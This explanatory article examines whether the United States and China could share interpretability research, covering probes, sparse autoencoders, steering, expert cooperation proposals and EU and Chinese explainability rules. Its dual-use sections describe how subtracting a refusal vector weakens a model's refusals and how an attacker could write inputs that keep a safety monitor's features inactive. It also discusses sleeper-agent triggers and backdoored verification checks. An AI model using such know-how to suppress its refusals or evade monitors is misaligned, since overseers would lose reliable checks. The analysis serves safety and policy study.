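# The dual-use character of interpretability research in scientific cooperation between rival states

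## What interpretability research is and why sharing it is disputed

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by examining its internal computation. Developers design the procedure by which a modern AI model learns, but they do not specify what it learns, and they usually do not know how the finished model arrives at an answer. Interpretability has become a subject of diplomacy because the United States and China, which are rivals in AI, can safely work together on few scientific subjects, and experts often name it as one of them. It contributes to AI safety and might one day help states check whether others are keeping an agreement. The objection to sharing it is that understanding how a model works also helps people build a stronger or cheaper one.

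Rivals have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. It is much less clear that states can share interpretability research without also helping rivals build more capable AI.

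### Weights, activations and layers

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer adds to each token's list twice. An attention module adds information from other tokens, and another block adds the result of processing each token's list separately. Because the layers add to the lists instead of overwriting them, researchers can split the final lists into contributions from individual parts of the model, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding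 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

Anyone who has the model can easily read its activations, but working out what they mean is harder. Single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so much of the field looks for directions, which are particular combinations of the units' values. How far an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the corresponding concept is present. This works for many concepts, though Barez and colleagues also list cases where it fails. A feature is a direction or unit that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

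Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field in which researchers try to identify the internal parts and algorithms that produce a behaviour. Explainability, a term lawmakers and regulators prefer, means giving people reasons for a system's outputs, with or without examining its internals.

### Three operations on one activation

Suppose a model's activation at some layer has two numbers instead of thousands, and for one request it is x = (1, 3). A researcher wants to know whether the model is about to refuse the request.

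The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. The researcher collects activations from requests that the model refused and from requests that it answered, and fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

p = σ(w·x + b)

comes out near 1 for refusals and near 0 for the rest. Here w·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Say the fit gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2. Then w·x = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, and p = σ(3 − 2) = σ(1), about 0.73. The probe puts the chance of a refusal at 73%.

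A probe finds only what the researcher already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without such guidance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder (the matrix W_e and the list b_e) computes a strength for every feature, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The decoder (W_d and b_d) then rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Training adjusts both to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many activations:

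loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it penalizes any use of features.

In the example, the dictionary contains three features: refusal, with the direction (0.6, 0.8); formal wording, with (0.8, −0.6); and casual wording, with (−0.8, 0.6). These are the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, and b_e and b_d are zero. The encoder gives strengths of 3, −1 and 1, and ReLU turns them into f = (3, 0, 1). The decoder returns 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3), which is exactly the original activation. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Leaving out casual wording would give the reconstruction (1.8, 2.4), a squared error of 1 and a loss of 1.3, so training keeps it. With λ = 2 the loss is 8 with casual wording and 7 without it, so training leads to the shorter and less accurate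 description. In practice the features come without names, so researchers or other AI models have to name them by looking at the texts on which each feature is strong.

The last operation is steering, which changes the model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector v to the activation, with a number α for the strength:

x′ = x + αv

Let v be the probe's own weights, (0.6, 0.8), and let α = −3. The new activation is (1, 3) − (1.8, 2.4) = (−0.8, 0.6). The probe now gives σ(0 − 2), about 0.12, and the sparse autoencoder gives f = (0, 0, 1), so the refusal feature is now zero and the casual-wording feature is unchanged. With α = 2, the probe's output rises to σ(3), about 0.95. The same holds for other numbers, because the probe's score at x + αw is w·x + b + α‖w‖² before σ is applied. A step along the weights therefore always changes the score, by an amount the researcher chooses, so the weights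 used to detect a property can also be used to change it.

The algebra guarantees a change in the probe's reading, but the model's behaviour changes only if later layers use that direction, and Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can pick up information the model never uses. Often, though, later layers do use the direction. Barez and colleagues describe a refusal vector, the average difference between activations on requests that a model refuses and on matched requests that it answers. Projecting an activation onto this vector measures the tendency to refuse, and adding or subtracting the vector can strongly change that tendency. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers a similar technique for character traits, called persona vectors, which developers can use to monitor a trait and to suppress it when further training has introduced it by accident. However,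 a steering vector that works on one set of inputs often works less well on related ones, with no sign that it has failed.

Barez and colleagues call such techniques "inherently dual-use", meaning that they can be misused. Someone who can suppress harmful behaviour with a vector can also induce it, and an attacker who knows which features a safety monitor tracks can try to write inputs that leave them inactive. The dispute between states is mainly about another kind of dual use, in which research done for safety may also make models more capable or cheaper. A technique can be open to misuse without having this effect. For example, subtracting a refusal vector makes a model more compliant, but not better at mathematics or cheaper to run.

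### Access to models

All three operations require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access lets an outside examiner attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further to see what it can be made to do. The paper separately defines outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

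Giving an examiner more access to a system creates computing costs and a security risk for the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the stronger the access, the closer the examiner comes to being able to rebuild the system.

Permission is hardly an issue for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights. A laboratory in Beijing can probe, decompose and steer an American open-weight model, and an American laboratory can do the same with a Chinese one. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders use the model through an interface. Interpretability work on a closed model therefore needs the developer's permission and, if the researchers come from a rival state, probably a government's as well.

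### Channels and kinds of cooperation

The United States and China have held few official talks on AI; Bucknall and colleagues mention a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Academic exchange is much more common. By their account, researchers in the two countries collaborate with each other more than researchers in any other pair of countries. Track II dialogues fall between these two levels. They are unofficial talks in which experts from different states can test ideas without committing their governments.

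The case for cooperation often rests on pre-competitive research, which competitors can share because it gives none of them a market or strategic advantage. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda with contributors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, calls much the same thing "areas of mutual interest". It draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards because an accident is bad for both. The comparison holds for AI only where knowledge about safety stays separate from knowledge about performance.

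Verification means checking whether a party's claims about its AI systems, or about its compliance with an agreement, are true. It is narrower than investigation, a difference Bucknall and colleagues illustrate with training data. An investigator tries to discover what data went into a model, while a verifier receives a model and a dataset and confirms or refutes the claim that the model was trained on that dataset. A state can accept verification more easily because, in principle, the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. Most interpretability methods, especially sparse autoencoders, are tools for discovery, so using them for verification would mean restricting what the inspector sees.

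### The case for sharing and the case against

Supporters of sharing point out that interpretability is a science. It studies how neural networks compute, much as biology studies how cells function, and other researchers have to be able to repeat the work and find its mistakes. Barez and colleagues accept that the field is dual-use but reject this as a reason to restrict research, arguing that openness exposes failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

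The safety benefit, moreover, does not stop at a border. Consider a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until some trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. Ordinary testing can miss it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers took the difference between activations for a "yes" and for a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. That direction alone, computed without any example of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour, separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. A country has good reason to want its rival to catch such a model before release. (How well these methods do when auditors don't know what they are looking for is a separate matter, which experiments have begun to test.)

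Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability could also help verify that states comply with future AI treaties, though they present this as one of their more speculative ideas.

Supporters of sharing can also argue that the danger is small. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), a paper on tracing how a model computes a single answer, describes the benefits of interpretability as "largely defensive" and states that its own method does not improve what models can generate. In Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), which collects opinions from people in the field, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper points out that techniques for making a model easier to interpret tend to make it perform worse.

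Hobbhahn and Chan also set out the opposing case, that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. Better biology led to better medicine, and there is no obvious reason why neural networks should be an exception. Sharkey and colleagues list faster and better models among the goals of their own field. Potts (2025) goes further in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. One of his early examples is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a classifier that beat the existing ones. He is far less confident about safety, where he writes that he has no success story to point to. His evidence counts against describing the field as safety research with a few side effects. However, he uses the term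 "interpretability" broadly, to include almost any close analysis of how networks behave, so his list of improvements is longer than a strict definition would allow.

Hobbhahn and Chan concede that most advances in AI had come from high-level insight and trial and error, and that interpretability had contributed very little. They doubt that this is reassuring, because the field may not yet have been good enough to have much effect on anything. This is the hardest point for supporters of sharing, who argue that interpretability is both harmless and useful. It looks harmless while it is weak, but it has to become strong before it can detect a deceptive model or support a treaty. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, who signed as Lucius, thought that the level of understanding needed for safety would carry a high risk of massive gains in capability.

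Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, agrees that the two kinds of benefit would grow together. He still favours publication because he thinks interpretability does far more for safety than most AI research does. So the disagreement is more about how large the capability externalities (gains in capability or efficiency that result from research done for safety) are relative to the benefit than about whether they exist.

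Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that advances capabilities worldwide from research that helps a rival catch up. A country that is ahead may tolerate the first and refuse the second, even if the total gain is the same. The safeguards researchers have proposed for their own community do not carry over well to rival states. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing sensitive work first with a small circle of trusted people. Nate Soares, another of those they consulted, would like a community whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use the results to build stronger models. A rival state's laboratories are outside any such circle almost by definition, and any promise they made would need to be verified.

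### What can be shared, and what a rival could gain

Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that there is no general answer and that each piece of work needs its own decision. To make that decision, it helps to distinguish four things that people tend to conflate when they talk about sharing interpretability research.

| What is shared | Example | What a rival could gain most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The procedure for training a sparse autoencoder | The ability to study its own models, with any gain depending on what it finds there |
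| Tools | Software, or a finished sparse autoencoder for an open-weight model | Savings in time and computing on the same studies |
| General findings | A discovery about how transformers use attention | Efficiency or better training, in any model of similar design |
| Findings about a particular model | The direction that corresponds to refusal in a named model | Sensitive information about that model |

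The gains in the right-hand column are of three kinds. Efficiency means getting the same performance with less computing or memory. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of identifying steps in a model's computation that it can skip without changing its final output. Better training means getting a more capable model from the same resources, for instance by learning which training examples produce a desired ability or which component a new architecture should include. Sensitive information is anything about a model, its safeguards or its training that the owner would rather keep from a rival. It can help an attacker even if it is useless for building anything.

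Tools belong in a separate category because they can save a great deal of work. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders, a more elaborate relative of the sparse autoencoder, for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time. A group that downloads the trained transcoders avoids that computation, although they describe a model whose weights were already public.

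A single publication may contain several of these at once. A paper on refusal might describe a method for finding a model's refusal direction, release the code, report that many models have such a direction, and publish the direction for a particular model. Researchers could share the first three with a rival and withhold the last, but this gives limited protection if the model is open-weight, because anyone with the method and the code can work out the direction.

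## Where expert proposals for US-China cooperation place interpretability

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups of experts tried to identify AI safety topics that the United States and China could discuss, or study together, at little risk to either. None recommended interpretability as a safer topic. Two groups said its findings had already helped people build models that cost less to run or handle longer texts, and a third did not assess it. The largest group, which had both Chinese and American members, named it as a research priority but did not mark it as an area of common interest between rivals.

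### The risks of discussing safety research

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects worth discussing in Track II dialogues and unlikely to do damage. The first danger they considered was proliferation, which means spreading information about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities. (By "dual-use" they mean that a system can serve both civilian and military purposes and, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones.) The second was unintended capabilities disclosure, which means that a rival learns how advanced a country's AI is when that country's government wanted to keep this secret.

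Most of the recommended subjects concern governance, such as how developers should arrange outside audits, and only three are listed as technical safety methods. Multi-agent safety aims to prevent harm when AI systems interact, like the harm simple algorithms caused in the 2010 "flash crash" of financial markets. It improves the interactions more than the individual systems. Power aversion aims to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to acquire, which if anything makes the system less capable. Anomaly detection is a safeguard that detects when a system behaves strangely, for instance because an input is very different from its training data, and false alarms may even slow the system down.

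These reasons do not apply well to interpretability, which studies how individual models work and can suggest how to build better ones. Guest and Williams also warn that work in even their three areas could reveal capabilities when a technique depends on the details of a particular system. Interpretability techniques nearly always depend on such details, since a probe or a sparse autoencoder normally works only on the model it was trained for.

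These fields overlap, however. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that a monitor can be an anomaly detector, and that monitors can read a model's "internal cognition" as well as its inputs and outputs. An anomaly detector that reads activations belongs to both interpretability and anomaly detection. The probe that separated a sleeper agent's triggered inputs from ordinary ones comes close to being such a detector. Two delegations could therefore discuss this part of interpretability as anomaly detection. Much of the same reasoning would apply, because such a monitor raises an alarm without explaining how to improve the model.

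Guest and Williams also consider the added risk low if participants discuss recent safety research using only published papers. They concede that the talks might be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems, but doing so could also reveal secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks in four areas of cooperation: verification, shared protocols (such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents), research infrastructure, and model evaluations. They judge verification and protocols to be less difficult for rivals to cooperate on. They do not assess interpretability, but the risks are general enough to apply to it, as shown here in the right-hand column.

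| Risk | Bucknall and colleagues on verification research | Possible form in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing capabilities worldwide | Unlikely if a method only attests to a known property | A finding about transformers leads to a better architecture |
| Advancing a rival's capabilities in particular | Avoidable if the parties check only what all of them already know | A gain in efficiency helps the side with fewer chips the most |
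| Exposing sensitive information | Inspectors in a data centre may learn about its hardware and security systems | Activations from a closed model reveal its design or safeguards |
| Giving a rival the chance to do harm | A rival hides a backdoor in a jointly built check and feigns compliance | A rival helps to train a probe that ignores a trigger of its choosing |

How serious these risks are depends on what the two sides share. A published study of an open-weight model exposes little that a rival could not find out alone, so the third risk is small. The first two remain, because a rival can use a general finding about transformers just as well when it comes from a public model.

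Interpretability appears once in the paper, when Bucknall and colleagues cite NNsight, a software package for working with the internals of open-weight models, as an example of research infrastructure. They consider infrastructure harder to share than verification methods, partly because software written for safety research may also speed up capabilities research. But they add that this speedup may be minimal, given how much software already exists, and that infrastructure open to both sides is less likely to give one of them an undetected lead.

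These proposals rank topics by risk alone, which puts interpretability at a disadvantage. Guest and Williams leave open how much safety benefit would justify some proliferation, and Bucknall and colleagues do not examine the benefits specific to each area. A topic can rank highly because it is harmless, even if discussing it would achieve little.

### How a finding could help a rival

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes several ways safety research can strengthen a competitor. Some techniques do so directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can instil values that Americans support or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Developers can also repurpose safety work, for example by using a test of a model's cyberattack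 skills to train those skills. Interpretability helps less directly, by supplying insights that someone later uses for another purpose. According to RAND, interpretability discoveries have "in a few cases" inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that improved efficiency.

The indirect route, in which another group turns an interpretability finding into a better design, possibly years later, is the hardest to control. Officials can know before a meeting that human feedback makes models more useful and decide whether to discuss it, but the people who share an interpretability finding may not know its uses. The case-by-case decisions that Hobbhahn and Chan recommend would tend to miss such findings.

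Guest and Williams make a similar point in a footnote. They distinguish research that makes a system easier to steer from research that makes it fundamentally more capable, and write that safety-motivated interpretability "seems to have contributed" to longer context, meaning that a model can take in more text at once. One of the papers they cite introduced Hyena, an alternative to the transformer's attention. This is thin evidence for a general rule, since the footnote is tentative and RAND names no architecture. The two passages show that policy experts take seriously the possibility that interpretability advances capabilities, but the size of the effect depends on how much interpretability contributed to those architectures.

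RAND is particularly concerned about who would benefit from more efficient systems. These systems are no safer, but developers with fewer resources can use them more easily. The commentary gives the example of developers in China, where American export controls restrict access to advanced chips. A gain in efficiency could therefore raise capabilities worldwide and also help one rival more than the other. But a laboratory with plenty of chips can also adopt the efficient design and use the savings to train a larger model, so the gap narrows only if the laboratory with fewer chips gains more.

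RAND grants that there is truth in the objection that keeping insights secret would only delay China's researchers, who are highly skilled and would sooner or later discover most of the same things. But it argues that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

That answer is reasonable for unpublished findings, but it does not apply to published ones, which Chinese researchers can read immediately. If a few months can determine who is ahead, they can also determine whether a Chinese laboratory learns how to detect a deceptive model before or after releasing one. RAND starts from the premise that the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever people develop them. On that premise, a delay in safety knowledge harms the United States too. The commentary does not weigh this harm against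 the value of the lead.

### Permissive action links and the case for non-technical topics

Permissive action links are the standard example of sharing safety technology with an enemy. Bucknall and colleagues use them to illustrate how a country leading in a technology may share part of it unilaterally if sharing is technically feasible and serves its own interests. RAND draws two further lessons from the same history.

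One lesson is that cooperation depends on earlier contact. American and Soviet experts already knew each other, which helped when the United States decided to share the technology. The lack of similar contact with China and Pakistan hindered cooperation, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND concludes that American experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts now, even if they only restate points of agreement and reveal nothing new.

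The other, less encouraging lesson is that a safety measure can lead its recipient to take more risks. American policymakers were reluctant to give the devices to Pakistan because they feared that better control over launches would encourage it to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall risk. RAND compares this to giving someone seatbelts and brakes, which may lead them to drive faster. Similarly, an army that trusts its AI more may use it in more dangerous places while the AI is still unreliable. This objection applies even when interpretability research has no capability externalities. A probe that detects deception doesn't make a model more capable, but a general might rely on the model because of it.

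The precedent of permissive action links is a better argument for sharing monitors than for sharing general interpretability findings. A permissive action link controls whether a weapon can go off, and explaining the early ones did not require explaining the weapon. A monitor such as a probe is similarly added to the model, and its principle takes a few lines to explain. Sharing research on how transformers compute is closer to explaining how the weapon itself works.

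RAND advises that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. It prefers subjects such as frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and the experience of setting up a safety institute. It also thinks the United States has more to learn from China on these subjects. In January 2025 it judged that the American research community was clearly ahead of the Chinese one on technical safety, which suggests that in an exchange about interpretability, knowledge would have passed mostly from the United States to China. By contrast, all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing.

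RAND admits that some non-technical topics could have the same seatbelts-and-brakes effect, but it separates technical from non-technical subjects more strictly than other experts do. Guest and Williams accept a few technical topics, and Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research, which is highly technical, among the more suitable areas for cooperation.

### Confirming a claim or uncovering a property

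Bucknall and colleagues consider verification unlikely to advance capabilities as long as it only confirms existing claims, such as how much computing power a developer used in a training run. They allow for exceptions such as formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, because it could uncover properties the developers did not know about.

Interpretability can serve both purposes, but the choice of tool matters. An inspector might be allowed to see only the output of the earlier probe, which has weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2. For the activation x = (1, 3), the weighted sum is 3 and the output is 0.73. The activation (5, 0) gives the same output, because 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 is also 3. The inspector can confirm that the model is leaning towards refusal, but cannot tell which of the infinitely many activations that give this output is the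 actual one.

The sparse autoencoder distinguishes the two activations. It gives (1, 3) strengths of 3 for refusal, 0 for formal wording and 1 for casual wording, and it gives (5, 0) strengths of 3, 4 and 0. An inspector who sees these strengths learns about the wording without having asked, and anyone who also has the decoder can rebuild the complete activation. The probe protects the developer only if the inspector cannot choose many different probes. In this example, a second probe with the weights (0.8, −0.6) would be enough to work out both numbers. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so working them all out would take thousands of probes, but each new probe reveals a little more.

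Applied to the uses that researchers have in mind for interpretability, the distinction gives roughly this division:

| Subject | Confirming a known claim | Uncovering an unknown property |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Checking that an agreed probe responds to an agreed list of harmful requests | Finding out what else influences whether the model refuses |
| Backdoors | Checking that a trigger which the developer has disclosed no longer works | Searching for triggers that nobody has disclosed |
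| Dangerous knowledge | Checking that a named set of features has become weaker | Searching for dangerous knowledge that remains elsewhere in the model |
| Architecture | Repeating a published experiment on an open-weight model | Working out which components produce an ability |

The uses in the middle column are easier for rivals to share, but many of the claims that matter most for safety are claims that something is absent. Checking a known claim such as "this model has no hidden objective" requires a search for things that nobody has described. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests, for instance, that understanding a model's mechanisms could help verify that developers have succeeded in making it unlearn dangerous capabilities. An inspector can confirm that particular features have weakened, but has to look for whatever may be left to confirm that the capability is gone.

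Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of how to limit what an inspector learns. Its members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution is fixed in advance. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. An agreed probe would correspond to a certified sensor, although both sides would still need to know that the reading came from the right model.

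Whoever holds the weights of an agreed probe may also know how to weaken the model's refusals, because those weights can double as a steering vector. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, to guard against hidden backdoors. For a probe, that would mean publishing the direction an attacker would want to know.

### Common interests and uncertain value

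The *Singapore Consensus* is the nearest thing to a joint Chinese and American view of interpretability, although its contributors wrote as individuals and not for their governments or employers. The planning committee for the 2025 edition included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference that discussed it. A second edition followed a May 2026 meeting of participants from 13 countries. Contributors to the second edition included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with staff of four Chinese companies that do not appear in the 2025 list: Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group.

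In 2025 the contributors labelled these topics an "area of mutual interest": thresholds for unacceptable risk, some research on assessing dangerous capabilities, records of AI incidents, and assessments of how well risk-management frameworks work. In 2026 they added, among other things, filters that keep harmful material out of training data, risk management for open-weight models, and common standards for AI agents. They did not give interpretability the label in either edition. Both editions state that not every example has been labelled, so the omission does not show that the contributors decided against interpretability.

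The 2025 introduction lists "certain verification mechanisms" among the promising areas for cooperation, and the contributors discuss interpretability in a chapter on verification. But the chapter and the introduction use "verification" in different senses, so this doesn't establish that interpretability belongs on the list. In the chapter, as in engineering generally, the word means assessing whether a system meets its specification, which a developer can do alone. The introduction takes its list from Bucknall and colleagues, who mean checking a claim that one party makes to another. A technique that helps Anthropic test its own model does not necessarily help the Chinese government check Anthropic's claims about that model.

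The borrowing is also a reason not to read too much into the similarity of these lists, as is the partial overlap among the people who contributed to them. Several of Bucknall's co-authors, including Saad Siddiqui, Robert Trager and Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*, and Guest and Williams thank Siddiqui for input on their brief.

The contributors' assessment of interpretability became more cautious between the two editions. In 2025 they wrote that techniques for understanding how models work internally "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". In 2026 they found it unclear how much unique practical value, if any, mechanistic interpretability offers. In a smaller change, they wrote in 2025 that these techniques can in some cases determine what a model takes to be true or false, but in 2026 only that they can suggest it.

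The two positions are compatible. The earlier one is close to true by definition, since only a method that looks inside a model can assess what happens there. The later one concerns whether looking inside works better than simpler methods, such as studying the model's answers. The contributors had already named beating such methods as a goal in 2025. Practical use had grown by 2026, when some developers were using interpretability to supplement their safety evaluations and monitor deployed models. The 2026 edition still credits it with unique ways of finding deception, but the contributors were not convinced that it gave better results than the alternatives.

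Doubts about whether interpretability can expose deceptive models weaken the case for sharing it but do little to reduce the risk, because a finding that doesn't help expose such a model could still help someone design a more efficient architecture. The doubts also make competing approaches more attractive. The 2026 contributors describe research that studies models through their behaviour, much as psychologists study people. Such research often doesn't require access to weights, which would make it easier for rivals to cooperate on, though the contributors doubt that it could provide very strong assurances.

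Both editions suggest using hardware to check compliance with international agreements. Mechanisms built into AI chips could show who is running what, where and on what scale. In 2026 the contributors labelled these mechanisms an area of mutual interest, on the grounds that states could use them to verify commitments across borders without exposing sensitive intellectual property. Neither edition mentions international agreements in its discussion of interpretability.

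## What Chinese and EU law mean by explainability

None of these expert proposals binds a government, so scientists who want to work with colleagues in a rival state may look for a mandate in law. The European Union and China both have rules on making AI transparent or explainable, and American policy documents use the same words. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found that concern about transparency towards users was an area of strong overlap.

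The agreement between Chinese and EU law is narrow, because most of these rules govern what a company tells its customers, its users or a regulator. A company can usually comply without knowing how its model computes an answer, which is what mechanistic interpretability tries to find out.

### Explaining decisions under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those banks use to assess borrowers or employers use to select staff. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", which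 allows for systems with no such ability.

To "interpret" an output in this sense is to understand what it means and how far to trust it. A bank can do that with a clear description of the score and a table of error rates, without learning anything about the system's activations.

Article 86, also in the European Commission's edition, gives people who suffer a serious adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Deployers have often bought the system from another company and may have no access to its weights, so the article would make little sense as a duty to analyse the model's internals. The right applies only where no other EU law already grants it.

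The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and it entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires, in a case about a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the firm that ran the check had to explain which personal data it had used and how, in terms the customer could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

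A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with this older right under the GDPR. Article 86 does cover some decisions that the GDPR may not, since it also applies when an employee makes the final decision based on an AI system's output.

### Which EU duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to National Law Review, the regulation postponed the high-risk rules for several uses, including credit assessment.

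| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| GDPR: information about the logic of automated decisions | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13: information from developers to deployers | No. It starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanations to affected people | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 50: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
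| AI Act, duties for the most advanced general-purpose models | Yes, since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

The amended timetable, Article 113 on the website ai-act-law.eu, postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the act has therefore granted the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written before the change, gives the same date. But the right depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that start only in December 2027.

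Another amendment supports the later date. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start, the act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every system that banks use today is in that position. A bank that keeps its present system unchanged could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, even after 2027. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

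The GDPR right may change too. The law firm Freshfields reports that the EU is still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity rules, and expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Access to model internals under the EU code

The EU rules that come closest to interpretability are in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code offers them a way to do so. Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The European Commission says most of the companies concerned have signed the code, but signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act.

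Signatories commit to giving the teams that evaluate a model adequate access to it. Where appropriate, this includes its activations, its gradients (which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output) and its logits (the raw scores used to select the next token). It can also include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Signatories must offer comparable access to independent outside evaluators. They must also use such evaluators before release, unless the model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model or they cannot find anyone qualified.

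An evaluator with this access could train a probe or a sparse autoencoder, but the code doesn't require it. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much the model helps people carry out a task, but no interpretability technique. The access provision is the one most useful to interpretability researchers, but it doesn't mention explainability. "Lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" appears elsewhere in the code, as one possible source of systemic risk in a list that also includes the number of users.

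Under the code, outside evaluators also get free access to models after release, on different terms. For this access, the code lists the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning that either version produces before answering, but it does not list activations. A signatory cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

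Researchers from a rival state would struggle to use these provisions. Signatories choose the evaluators, who need their own security procedures and must agree to protect confidential information. The chapter also provides for background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights of an unreleased model. An American company that turned down an evaluator from a Chinese university could cite its security commitments under the same code.

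### Explainability in Chinese rules

Chinese authorities use the word "explainability" more readily than the EU does, but they attach few firm duties to it. At the end of 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that decide which videos or search results a user sees. The rules took effect in March 2022. Article 12 encourages companies to make their rules for searching, ranking and displaying content more transparent and explainable. Article 16 requires companies to tell users that they use an algorithm and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms. Under Article 17, users can turn off personalised recommendations, and a company whose algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests must give an explanation.

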